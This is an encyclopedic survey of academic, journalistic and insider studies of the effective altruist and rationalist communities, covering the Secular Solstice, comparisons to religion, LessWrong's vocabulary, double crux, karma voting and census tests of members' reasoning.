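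Joanna Wiaterek applied the term to effective altruism in "Being an EA", an undergraduate dissertation in social anthropology written between August 2022 and May 2023. Wiaterek asked what "being an EA" meant to individual members in several countries, and what kind of altruism they practised. Wiaterek uses a few ethnographic examples and draws no conclusions from them about the movement as a whole. FTX collapsed partway through the research, so the dissertation also records some members' second thoughts about calling themselves effective altruists.

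Wiaterek also concludes that effective altruists' giving resembles sharing, extended across space and time. Anthropologists often distinguish sharing, in which people let others have a portion without expecting a return, from gift exchange, in which the receiver owes something. Effective altruists share income with strangers on another continent or people not yet born, much as a hunter shares meat with whoever is in the camp.

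Dan Artus's 2018 dissertation on effective altruists in London describes members' lives in more detail. Griffes (2019), in *Radical Consequence and Heretical Knots*, brought it to the EA Forum, where readers debated particular passages. Artus treated ethics as the open question "what shall I do?" and observed how people used data to answer it. A woman he calls Claire tried to keep emotion out of her moral decisions and relied on charity evaluators because they had done more research than she ever could. She also said effective altruists fairly commonly used their feelings deliberately, for instance by watching footage of factory farms when they needed motivation. Another member described giving to an ineffective local charity as a guilty pleasure, like buying an ice cream.

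Artus thought effective altruists cared deeply about distant strangers, though critics often complain that they see numbers where they should see people. He thought they tended to feel this care after working out where they could do the most good. He called their combination of data, self-discipline and giving a "heretical knot", and argued that the combination offended outsiders more than any one practice in it. One forum reader thought the knot was that a person could always do more good, so effective altruists keep second-guessing themselves and burn out.

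Artus also followed a volunteer who left, "Sarah", whose experience a survey of current members would miss. She objected little to any particular practice, but she found the movement elitist, and the future it offered her did not match the person she wanted to be. A forum reader with the username Khorton thought this explained other departures too, suggesting that some people accept the reasoning but cannot see themselves as the hero who earns a fortune in a very unequal world and then gives it away. If so, people can leave a lifestyle movement over its lifestyle alone, which fits the emphasis Haenfler and colleagues place on identity.

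The term "lifestyle movement" suits effective altruism's giving pledge and vegan dinners much better than its organisations. A movement that worked mainly through its members' habits would have little use for Coefficient Giving, which distributes a billionaire couple's money, or for a careers service that steers graduates towards particular jobs. Effective altruists also judge a way of life by its results, so by their own reasoning, someone who could do more good by eating meat and advising a ministry ought to do that. The term fits the rationalists even less, because they make almost no demands on how other members live.

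Both dissertations are small student projects, and Khorton was not sure how much of the London community Artus had captured. They describe well what being an effective altruist can feel like, but they don't show how many people feel that way.

### Epistemic community

The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" in 1992. He meant a network of experts who influence policy because governments need their knowledge, and who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a practical aim. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four Princeton colleagues (Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang) use the term more loosely, for any community that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. In their 2024 *First Monday* paper, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", they argue that overlapping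 groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community".

Ahmed presented the work in progress at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, whose summary of the talk lists four "sites" that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Each can recruit people as well as produce ideas. The published paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, chooses a career in AI safety, joins a technology company and spends evenings reading research on the forums where the interest began. By the end, the community that shaped the student's choices is also influencing what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

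This study is closer to document analysis than to ethnography, though later papers sometimes call it an ethnography. Its four sites are kinds of activity, and its evidence is mostly what the community publishes. On the philosophy podcast Overthink, in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explained that the team began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaker, to find out who did AI safety work. She also mentioned a study in which the team asked people what working on alignment (making an AI system's goals match human values) involves. Princeton CITP lists that study as a separate collaboration. The Luma announcement of a later talk, *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, describes Ahmed as adding fieldwork among American AI engineers to her research. She had mixed with people in this world for years as a graduate student at Berkeley,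 but that contact was not fieldwork.

Because the study starts from a list of one donor's grants, it will over-represent whatever that donor liked in 2022. Ahmed is also an open critic, who told Overthink that many researchers regard the field's output as pseudo-scientific and fear-mongering. The paper appeared in a special issue whose editors discussed it on a podcast, Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The same issue carried the article on "TESCREAL", a critics' acronym for a bundle of ideologies that includes rationalism and effective altruism. None of this makes the description wrong, but it does mean that we learn more from the study about how the community spreads its ideas than about why intelligent people find them convincing.

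Unlike "tribe", the label explains how a small network gained so much influence. According to Ahmed, the AI safety community built its own philanthropies, non-profits, think tanks and polling organisations, and supplied the press and policymakers with their results. She did not accuse it of corrupting those institutions, which other interests had long used in the same way.

Sociologists have since questioned whether AI safety is a single community. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, combines three studies. The first looks at how technical experiments make speculative dangers tangible, for example by building small models that misbehave. The second maps who writes papers with whom, and finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to companies. The third examines job advertisements, in which organisations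 try to describe candidates for work that is not yet fully defined. The paper concludes that AI safety is a "space between fields", a trading zone where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people and ideas. On this view, AI safety researchers need not share effective altruism's values.

Much of the disagreement arises because studies draw the group's boundary in different places. LessWrong enforces common standards. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how the forum's users talk about AI risk, describes moderators who check every newcomer's first contribution for quality and fit. A company's safety team hires on other grounds. People in AI safety also disagree about the limits of their field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest possible definition, under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce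 harm from AI counts as AI safety, including work on biased hiring software. They find that AI safety researchers and organisations often think and talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition.

If shared ways of producing knowledge define an epistemic community, someone should look at those ways directly. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, made a start with ten alignment papers. Nine had a substantive discussion of their own limitations. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central result. Ten papers is a tiny sample, so the true rate could be well above zero. When a feature turns up in none of *n* papers, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval that Navaie uses (the Wilson interval) is

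z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For *n* = 10 this is 3.84 / 13.84, which would mean that at most about 28 per cent of alignment papers had an independent check. However, Navaie coded all ten papers alone. Navaie also chose the papers by topic, so their authors may have no connection to the forums that Ahmed and her colleagues describe.

The missing checks could result from the field's origins. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem and so avoided academia's problems, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

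### Religion and the Secular Solstice

People who compare rationalism to a religion can point to its festival, the Secular Solstice. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who had moved from Catholicism to humanism, held the first one in a New York apartment in December 2011. Twenty people came, and they lit the room with oil lamps, plasma balls and toy lightsabers. Fifty came the next year and 150 the year after, according to the festival's website.

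A Secular Solstice evening opens with bright lights and cheerful songs, then grows more sombre as organisers put out the lamps. Near the end someone tells a personal story of hardship by the light of a single candle. The candle goes out, everyone sits in complete darkness, and then the lights return with songs about what people might still achieve. *Secular Solstice Roundup 2025* calls the three parts light, night and dawn. The organisers' guide on the Secular Solstice site says the holiday should feel sacred but still rest on reason.

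Arnold hoped that atheists of every kind would take up the Secular Solstice, and Religion News Service's *Secular Solstice* (2014) introduced it as an observance for atheists, humanists and other freethinkers. He now accepts that it has become largely a rationalist tradition. On 6 December 2025 nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley theatre for the Bay Area event, which had a live band and a 28-person choir named after Thomas Bayes. Royster's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* reports that the guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and MIRI. Arnold told the audience in the dark that he did not think humanity was going to make it. Yudkowsky later stood up in the audience and said, "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." A small minority said afterwards that the focus on AI had alienated or annoyed them. Arnold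 thought that focus had been important to have once but would be unhealthy as a regular theme.

Whether any of this is religion depends on the definition. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim defined religion in 1912 as a set of beliefs and practices about sacred things, meaning things set apart from ordinary life and surrounded with prohibitions, that unites people in a moral community. His definition doesn't require a god, but the anthropologist Melford Spiro argued in 1966 that religion does require superhuman beings, or something close to them, and customary ways of dealing with them.

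The Solstice comes close to religion by Durkheim's definition. The writer Tara Isabella Burton attended the 2018 New York event with about 100 others and described it in *'Hacking the good' from religion at a secular solstice* (Religion News Service, 2018). The celebrants turned east, south, west and north to consecrate the space. They rose and called out "I am here" to affirm their presence in the community. One told Burton that they had been strangers before the previous year's event and a community afterwards. Anna Tchetchetkine, who helps run the Berkeley event, told Royster that it felt sacred to her, in a way.

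Two parts of Durkheim's definition, prohibition and the moral community, fit badly. Prohibition fits badly because the Secular Solstice's stories are open to revision. The festival's site says that they must agree with the best current understanding of the world, and that this sometimes means re-examining the ones it began with. Arnold has rewritten a favourite song for this reason. Its refrain used to say that humans wrote the Bible and God wrote the rocks; the new version says that time wrote the rocks and leaves out the Bible. The moral community fits badly because a festival may unite the people in the theatre, but it does little to unite the many rationalists who only read.

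By Spiro's definition, the rationalists do not have a religion. Many of them expect a superhuman being, in the form of a superintelligent AI, but they have no dealings with it. Nobody prays to it or tries to please it, except perhaps the few who were frightened by Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment on LessWrong about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes a church that does meet Spiro's definition. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered Way of the Future with the American tax authorities for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in 2021 and announced a revival in 2023.

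Figures on belief support the same conclusion. Plough's *Simulating Religion* (2018), an essay by a Christian whose wife had moved from reading rationalist blogs to Catholicism, quotes the 2016 LessWrong survey. Atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual made up 48 per cent, agnostics 8 per cent, spiritual atheists 5.5 per cent and committed theists 3.7 per cent. These add up to only 65 per cent, presumably because the base includes people who skipped the question, so the share of atheists among those who answered was higher. *From Paperclips to Bombs* puts the share of atheists at 67.1 per cent, apparently from the 2023 census. These numbers would rule out calling the community a religion if a religion needs a god, but they hardly matter under Durkheim's definition, which does not require one.

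Scholars who compare these communities to religions mostly mean something looser than either definition. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler calls the expectation of a superintelligence with a will of its own "implicit religion", a term for secular commitments that function somewhat like religious ones. The basilisk draws on Pascal's Wager, the argument that the stakes of heaven and hell make belief in God the prudent bet. Singler notes the tension between this borrowing and the community's open contempt for religion. She observes in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Belief in the future* that people often apply the label "rationality" to things they agree with.

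The basilisk is weak evidence about rationalists in general. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents it as a larger and more influential community of belief than Levandowski's church. But Plough reports that only 10 per cent of respondents in 2016 had ever felt any anxiety about it, and that hardly any still did. Epstein also argues that computing culture recycles religious patterns because humans evolved them to cope with fear of death and the future. However, he finds the same patterns in start-ups and university lecture halls, so they do not distinguish LessWrong's users from the rest of the industry.

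In *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) warns that the idea of AI filling an empty "god-space" treats religion only as a response to need, almost a symptom, and leaves out desire, culture and beauty. Solstice-goers do talk about music and company at least as much as fear. In the same article, Singler criticizes the religion scholar Randall Reed, who matched superintelligence to the traditional attributes of God (all-powerful, all-knowing, present everywhere) and added that a superintelligent AI might really come to have such power. Singler replied that this overlooks how far the doom scenarios are themselves products of an apocalyptic culture. But where an idea came from does not settle whether it is true. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025), which carries the religious comparison into the debate over AI law, faces the same difficulty, because a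 regulator would still need to know whether the machines are dangerous.

Burton returned to the subject in 2023 with *Rational Magic*, published in The New Atlantis, which follows the post-rationalists, people who left or drifted from the rationalist community but still move in circles near it. Some had taken up tarot, Buddhist practice or rituals they invented themselves. Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared his years there to a "vitamin deficiency". He had thought the lack was a necessary sacrifice until depression and illness made him reconsider. Burton concludes that rationalists and post-rationalists both believe in "human godliness", the power of people to remake the world and themselves. But she also calls this a "quintessential liberal faith in human potential", and a faith that common is weak evidence that one subculture is a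 religion.

Rationalists respond to these labels in different ways. Alexander thinks people say "cult" because they have lost the words for anything between isolated individuals and an actual cult. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asks critics to be more specific. He thinks the word can refer to conformity and overconfidence, which small groups built around ideas should worry about, or to mere weirdness, which is harmless. Arnold, by contrast, seriously describes himself as a "village priest".

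Alex Altair, a software developer who has helped to organise Solstices, was intrigued by Plough's suggestion that the community is a kind of simulation of a religious one. He holds that a mind is a purely physical process, so a perfect simulation of one would itself be a mind. The essay extends this to holidays, arguing that candlelight, closeness and song should together produce the fellowship of a church without its doctrine. The festival began only in 2011, so nobody knows whether such fellowship can last for generations. The practice is spreading to other seasons. *Bay Summer Solstice 2026* invited people to a shoreline park in June to march to the sea, singing and drumming, and watch the sun go down.

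Effective altruism has no such festival, but its members also hear the comparison to religion. A commenter on *I want an ethnography of EA* recalled that Giles Fraser, a priest and journalist, had likened the atmosphere of EA London to "an evangelical youth group", and did not mean it unkindly.

### Who has done the fieldwork

Nobody appears to have published an ethnography of either community based on a year or more of fieldwork, the usual length. Students have done most of the in-person academic research. Nick Philips's 2015 thesis, "Rational Faith", preceded the work of Artus and Wiaterek. The most ambitious project is Sarah Paust's doctoral research in anthropology at the University of California, Los Angeles, which covers the United States and the Netherlands. It draws on the anthropology of religious conversion to study how people become effective altruists. It could fill the largest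 gap in the survey evidence if it follows people who lose interest as well as those who stay. UCLA still describes the research as planned.

Academic critics have mostly worked from texts. Mollie Gleiberman studied effective altruism's public and internal messages. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the literature on existential risk from AI for unstated assumptions, and urged researchers to think less about the worst conceivable outcome and more about how AI fits into society. Texts are a reasonable source for a movement that writes so much, but they over-represent people who like writing.

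Effective altruists have discussed the gap themselves. One commenter on *I want an ethnography of EA* thought the hardest step would be deciding what the community is and which part of it could represent the rest. The commenter added that prominent members would have to let a stranger observe and criticise them, the researcher would need real access, and the community would have to listen to the results. Another commenter thought effective altruists would make ideal subjects because they at least claim to welcome criticism.

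Journalists have filled part of the gap. The fullest account of the rationalists by an outsider is *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), by the British science journalist Tom Chivers. Burton calls it an ethnography, which is a loose use of the word. Chivers interviewed rationalists, visited the Bay Area and read a great deal, but journalists choose interviewees who suit the story and need not explain their choices. Burton's own interviewees in 2023 were mainly people who had grown disillusioned, so their accounts help explain why people leave but are a poor guide to how many do. More recently, the writer Jasmine Sun has gone to the parties and conferences of Silicon Valley's AI subcultures for what she calls an "anthropology of disruption". Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for a podcast, notes that many of her conversations were off the record, so readers cannot check them.

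The rest comes from insiders. Alexander writes about tribes, Arnold about ritual, and the census organisers about numbers. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts open-ended questions about the field's strategy, which is more interviewing than some of the outside studies report. Insiders get access easily and understand the jargon, but they may miss what they take for granted. One commenter on *I want an ethnography of EA* admitted to being repeatedly surprised when effective altruists did things nearly every community does, such as infighting or favouring people of high status. Another, who had grown up religious with several Protestant sects in the family, thought that members with a secular upbringing blamed such failings on irrational religion and so did not expect them in their own movement.

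## Shared texts, vocabulary and rules of argument

Rationalists argue by unusually explicit rules, and effective altruists have borrowed many of them. Members put percentages on their beliefs, offer bets, say in their essays how sure they are and look for the best version of an opponent's case. These habits are meant to aid thinking, but they also mark people as insiders. If a habit does improve thinking, people who practise it should be right more often than similar people who don't. They should have no such advantage if the habit mainly signals membership, and should practise it most where other members can see them.

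### The texts and their vocabulary

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Sequences, which four in ten respondents to the 2024 LessWrong census had read more or less in full. Yudkowsky compares beliefs to a map and the world to the territory, as a reminder that feeling certain is a fact about the person who feels it. A belief should "pay rent", meaning that it should lead its holder to expect some observations and not others. To "taboo" a word is to carry on an argument without it. Two people who argue over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest usually find that they agree once they replace "sound" with "vibrations in the air" or "someone's experience of hearing". To "notice confusion" is to treat a fact that doesn't fit as a sign that some belief is false. When Screwtape asked in the 2023 census which lesson people used most often, paying rent and noticing confusion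 tied for first, with 14 answers each.

Two short passages in the Sequences come close to liturgy. The Litany of Tarski is a template in which the speaker asks to believe something if it is true and to disbelieve it if it is false. The Litany of Gendlin holds that admitting a truth doesn't make it any worse. Both appeared often among the favourite quotations in Screwtape's report on the 2024 census. Screwtape also asked readers to contemplate the Litany of Tarski before they looked at the results on reasoning. As a meetup organiser, Screwtape had reason to hope the results would show that meetups make people more rational.

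Shorthand saves time among people who know it but excludes everyone else. When Duncan Sabien, then an instructor at CFAR, published *Double Crux* on LessWrong in January 2017, he did not explain the terms "TAPs" (trigger-action plans, or decisions to do a particular thing whenever a particular cue appears) and "Inner Simulator" (a person's ability to imagine an outcome and see whether it surprises them). One reader searched for both terms without success. The reader did not object to the techniques, but thought that treating them as common knowledge made LessWrong look like "a kind of elitist clique" to newcomers who badly wanted to belong. The community's own taboo exercise is a fair test here, because someone who understands a term can do without it.

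### Probabilities, bets and epistemic status

Words such as "likely" can hide a disagreement. In the later version of *Double Crux*, in CFAR's handbook, Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked for the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he then discovered that they meant anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance. With numbers, they would have seen at once that they disagreed. But a number helps only if somebody eventually compares it with what happened. Someone who talks like a forecaster, saying "I'm 70 per cent sure" in conversation, has no track record unless they keep score.

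People who bet on their estimates can lose money by being careless. The economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit", and Robin Hanson has argued since 1990 for markets in which people bet on scientific questions. The best-known bet with a rationalist dates from January 2017, when the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky 100 dollars. Yudkowsky owes him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan had to pay first because nobody can collect after the end of the world, so the bet works like a loan. At a real interest rate of 2 per cent, 100 dollars grows to about 129 in thirteen years. Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average only if the chance of never having to repay is above about 35 per cent (1 − 129/200). He joked that he took the bet because Caplan always wins. The stakes were small for both men, so the bet mostly served to put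 their odds on record. Larger stakes, or bettors who changed their odds after losing, would be better evidence that betting improves beliefs.

An "epistemic status" is a line at the head of an essay stating how far readers should trust it. Scott Alexander's blogs helped to make the practice familiar. In the handbook chapter on double crux, Sabien gives the status as "Preliminary/tentative", explains that the technique rests on informal theories of social interaction, and adds that it "has yet to receive formal study". This is useful because readers learn what is missing. Many other labels are jokes or general modesty, which shield the writer from criticism without informing the reader. By 2017 some LessWrong users preferred a statement of "epistemic effort", in which writers report what they did, such as reading three papers or thinking for ten minutes, which is easier to check than confidence.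 Nobody appears to have checked whether essays marked as confident are more accurate than those marked as speculative.

### Steelmanning, decoupling and taking ideas seriously

A "steelman", the opposite of a straw man, is an opponent's position restated in its strongest form. Arguers construct one before attacking the position, because beating a weak version proves little. However, the opponent may not recognise the improved position as their own. In 2011 Caplan proposed a stricter exercise, the "ideological Turing test", to check whether people understand a view they reject. They write a defence of that view, and judges try to tell it apart from defences by real believers.

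*Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, a member's list of discussion norms from February 2023, gives a similar reason for distrusting mere technique. It starts with truth-seeking and warns against "symmetric weapons", methods of persuasion that work as well for false claims as for true ones. In the 2023 census, 70 per cent of the 227 people who rated the list liked it and 5 per cent disliked it. Screwtape later wished for a placebo, a dummy set of norms that would show how many people approve of norms in general.

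"Decoupling" means judging a claim apart from its social meaning. The psychologist Keith Stanovich uses the term for reasoning about a supposition without letting other beliefs intrude. For example, many people accept the argument "All living things need water, and roses need water, so roses are living things" because they already believe the conclusion, which is true but doesn't follow from the premises. In 2018 the blogger John Nerst used the idea to explain public quarrels. "High decouplers" want to discuss a claim on its own, while "low decouplers" think its context is part of what it means. Both can be right. A scientist needs to ask whether a claim is true before asking who will like the answer. But if a manager wonders aloud, even hypothetically, how the office would run without one employee, that suggests to the employee that their job may be at risk.

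Rationalists tend to consider themselves high decouplers and use the term as praise. A fair test would give them two sets of flawed arguments, one with conclusions they like and one with conclusions they dislike, and compare how many flaws they find in each. Stanovich and colleagues found that the tendency to favour one's own side has little to do with intelligence, so a community's intelligence is no reason to assume it is exempt.

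"Taking ideas seriously" means acting on what an argument implies, even when the conclusion is strange. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone but doesn't change how they live has not taken the idea seriously in this sense. Alexander argued against the habit in 2013. He had read a series of crank histories of the ancient world and found each one convincing until he read its critics. He reasoned that most people can't tell a good argument from a merely clever one, so they are sensible to ignore clever arguments for odd conclusions.

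The 2024 census gives a rough measure of whether members act on such beliefs. The median respondent gave cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) a 10 per cent chance of working. Of 262 people, 13 had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, while 51 said that they would like to but hadn't got around to it. The census also borrowed a question from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the most important problem in their field was and why they weren't working on it. A larger share, about 45 per cent, said that they were working on it.

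### Double crux, step by step

Double crux is CFAR's procedure for making disagreements productive. A crux is a belief that supports another belief, so that a person who gave up the first would give up the second. A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. Sabien's running example is school uniforms. Suppose Ann is 80 per cent sure her child's school should require them, and Ben, another parent, is only 20 per cent sure.

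1. They establish that they disagree. A gap in confidence is enough, even if neither is certain.
2. They make the question concrete. "Should" could mean many things, so they ask whether this school should adopt a uniform next September.
3. They list their reasons separately and compare. Ann thinks that uniforms hide differences in family income and so reduce bullying, and that they make mornings easier. Ben thinks that they cost poor families money, and that bullies will always find something else to mock. Ann admits that she would want uniforms even if mornings stayed hard. Ben admits that a grant could cover the cost. The effect on bullying is left as the double crux.
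4. They check it by imagination, which Sabien calls "resonating". Ann pictures a good study that finds no effect on bullying, Ben pictures one that finds a large effect, and each looks for a lingering reluctance to switch sides.
5. They repeat the process until they reach something they can look up. They might ask how much of the bullying at this school concerns clothes, which the pupils could tell them.

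In the language of probability, let A be "the school should adopt uniforms" and B be "uniforms reduce bullying here":

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × (1 − P(B))

Suppose that both parents would be 90 per cent in favour of uniforms if B were true and 10 per cent in favour if it were false. Ann is 87.5 per cent sure of B, which gives 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. Ben is 12.5 per cent sure of it, which gives 0.2. Their whole disagreement about uniforms comes from their different beliefs about bullying, and good evidence on bullying would bring their views closer. If Ben would be only 30 per cent in favour after learning that B is true, he has another reason he hasn't mentioned, and they return to the third step. Sabien counts the exercise as a success once both accept the same if-then statements, even if they never agree on whether B is true.

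The procedure requires good faith, which Sabien defends using the example of a bag of marbles, 70 per cent of them black. Someone who always guesses black is right 70 per cent of the time, while someone who guesses black 70 per cent of the time and white 30 per cent of the time is right only 58 per cent of the time. Likewise, if most people are honest, assuming honesty produces the fewest mistakes. The argument is only about the number of mistakes, however, and a person who wrongly trusts a swindler usually loses more than one who wrongly doubts an honest neighbour.

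Readers who tried double crux had mixed results. At a Chicago meetup, pairs worked at blackboards with moderate success for about 15 minutes, and then most of the conversations lost focus. Another group chose organ donation as a practice topic, but they all supported it and struggled to imagine an opponent. One critic described rationalists without medical training who debated whether a surgeon was operating correctly, and who searched their own beliefs for cruxes when they should have opened a textbook. Another reader suspected that looking for cruxes does little, and that any task other than winning would improve an argument. An experiment could test this by comparing pairs who use double crux with pairs who take turns explaining their reasons.

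The closest thing to a test came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which in April and May 2023 brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together the groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. The answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close the gap of about twenty percentage points by about one point. Neither group's estimate moved far towards the other's.

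The journalist Dylan Matthews inferred that unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments could not explain the gap between the two sides, because so much exposure to those arguments had changed their views so little. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version, has "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle. This was a hard case because the event in dispute may lie decades away, but it is also the disagreement that rationalists most want to resolve.

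### Karma and moderation

LessWrong users vote on one another's posts and comments, and the votes affect how prominently each appears. A user's karma is the total of the votes they have received, and it determines how much their own votes count. *Vote Strength* lists a normal vote as worth one point, or two from a user with 1,000 karma. Clicking and holding casts a strong vote, worth 1 point from a newcomer, 3 at 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, 9 at 10,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. These weights may have changed, since a contributor to that page was unsure whether the underlying code was still current. The median respondent to the 2024 census had 89 karma, enough for a strong vote of 2 points. Five of the 207 who gave a figure had more than 10,000.

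Since 2022, comments have also had a separate agreement vote that doesn't affect karma, so a reader can mark a comment as both worth reading and wrong. Before that, anyone who downvoted an opinion they disagreed with also penalized its author for holding it. A researcher could use the two scores to test one of the community's main claims about itself, that members reward good reasoning regardless of its conclusion. If they do, many comments should have high karma but low agreement.

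The EA Forum uses the same software, and its users have objected to weighted votes. *Poll* describes a loop in which people with popular views earn karma, gain voting power and use it to raise similar views, while downvotes hide dissent and discourage dissenters. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* includes a complaint that insiders get up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders, but a commenter on it noted that nobody on the forum had reached 25,000 karma, so the actual maximum was 9 points. Defenders reply that experienced users judge better and are less likely to be trolls, and that weighting stops a crowd of first-time visitors from swamping a popular thread. The system also relies on users not to cast a strong vote every time or always on their own comments, which is bad manners, but users who hold back lose influence to those who don't.

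Moderators vet newcomers and choose which posts go on the front page. Established authors can set rules for the comments under their own posts and ban particular users from them. Yudkowsky made the case for strict moderation in his April 2009 essay "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism". He describes a forum that attracts good conversation until a fool arrives. The conversation gets slightly worse, and the members with the highest standards leave first. This lowers the average, so the next most demanding members leave too. The remaining members could stop this by removing people, but they see that as censorship. Yudkowsky replies that a forum is not a government, since people who dislike it can easily go elsewhere. He had seen many more communities die from too little moderation than from too much, and he urged LessWrong's users to downvote freely.

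His evidence was his own experience of online groups, and people who stay in a heavily moderated forum tend to approve of its moderation. LessWrong's later trouble with mass downvoting is also a problem for his argument. People still disagree about who harms a discussion. In August 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, banned a prolific long-time commenter for three years, after what he described as years of trying to change how the person argued. In the 2023 census, six people named this commenter as an underrated contributor, and only one other user had more mentions. The moderators publish many of the contributions they reject, so a researcher could ask outsiders to rate rejected and accepted contributions without telling them which were which.

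### Do members reason better?

Screwtape used the census to look for signs that reading the Sequences, attending meetups or taking a CFAR workshop improves reasoning. The first measure was the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the 2023 census, respondents gave on average a 56 per cent chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024. It didn't, so a forecast of 56 per cent scored 0.31. They also gave a 67.5 per cent chance that the Dow Jones share index would rise by July 2024, which it did, and that forecast scored 0.11.

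The second measure tested for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things together more likely than one of them alone. Screwtape split the 2024 respondents by whether their birth date was odd or even. One half gave separate probabilities for a forecast about President Trump's tariffs and one about government spending cuts, and the other half gave a single probability for both coming true. The average probability for both should not exceed the average for either one.

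The third measure was whether people's valuations were consistent. Someone who would trade two bicycles for a laptop, two laptops for a car and two cars for a bicycle, in either direction, would lose everything to a trader who kept going round the loop, gaining each time. Four questions formed a similar loop, covering the dollar value of a LessWrong subscription, the price of five extra IQ points, the IQ loss a person would accept for a year of chatbots, and the value of LessWrong relative to chatbots. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

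| Group | Average Brier score | Spending cuts alone | Tariffs and cuts together | Median inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 0.213 | 23.1% | 25.9% | 33 |
| Read all or nearly all the Sequences | 0.212 | 22.7% | 19.1% | 38 |
| Over five years in the community | 0.202 | 17.1% | 22.2% | 21 |
| Regular meetup attenders | 0.214 | 31.4% | 20.1% | 42 |
| Took a full CFAR workshop | not given | 13.6% | 27.3% | 20 |

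Luck plays a large part in these results, because only 80 people answered all the forecasting questions and everyone faced the same half-dozen events. The figures imply an average of 0.224 for people with five years or less in the community. The gap between them and the veterans is about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Reading the Sequences made almost no difference, and the best forecaster had read less than a quarter of them while the worst had read nearly all.

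The Sequences readers did better on the conjunction test than the other respondents, who gave about 30 per cent to the pair and 23 per cent to the cuts alone. The difference between the two groups is about two standard errors, which chance would produce roughly once in twenty comparisons. Screwtape compared several groups on several measures without choosing a hypothesis beforehand, and called the exercise a fishing expedition. The readers may also have learned to recognise the test, since Yudkowsky's essays explain the conjunction fallacy by name and at least one respondent suspected that something was going on.

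The valuations were very inconsistent in every group. The median answers valued five IQ points at 20,000 dollars, or 4,000 dollars a point, and a year of chatbots at 0.65 of a point, which makes chatbots worth about 217 dollars a month. LessWrong was valued at 0.9 times as much, or 195 dollars a month, but the median respondent would pay only 5 dollars. One reader replied with a list of *Issues with the dutch book beyond the marginal value of money* (a "Dutch book" is a set of trades that guarantees a loss). The questions differed in wording, a fifth IQ point may be worth less than the first, and people may have quoted the usual price of a subscription. These objections explain part of the gap but leave much of it unexplained.

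Two estimation questions are stronger evidence of overconfidence in a community that prizes calibration. In 2023 respondents guessed the weight of the Mars rover Opportunity and on average gave themselves a 22.4 per cent chance of being within 10 per cent, but only 11.7 per cent were. In 2024 they guessed the number of railway stations in Greater Tokyo and gave themselves a 19.7 per cent chance, but none of the 241 succeeded. Screwtape regretted the Tokyo question because its terms were vague, and most people are overconfident on hard questions.

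Studies of CFAR's workshops have mostly measured things other than reasoning. Before the 2012 workshops, staff interviewed participants in their randomised trial about intellectual topics and coded the answers for the quality of their reasoning, but they dropped the coding because it was unreliable and laborious. According to *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, CFAR's 2015 study found that participants became less neurotic and more conscientious. Conscientiousness rose by 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 59th percentile. People who seek out a workshop during a difficult period may improve anyway, and a rise in conscientiousness doesn't show that they reason better.

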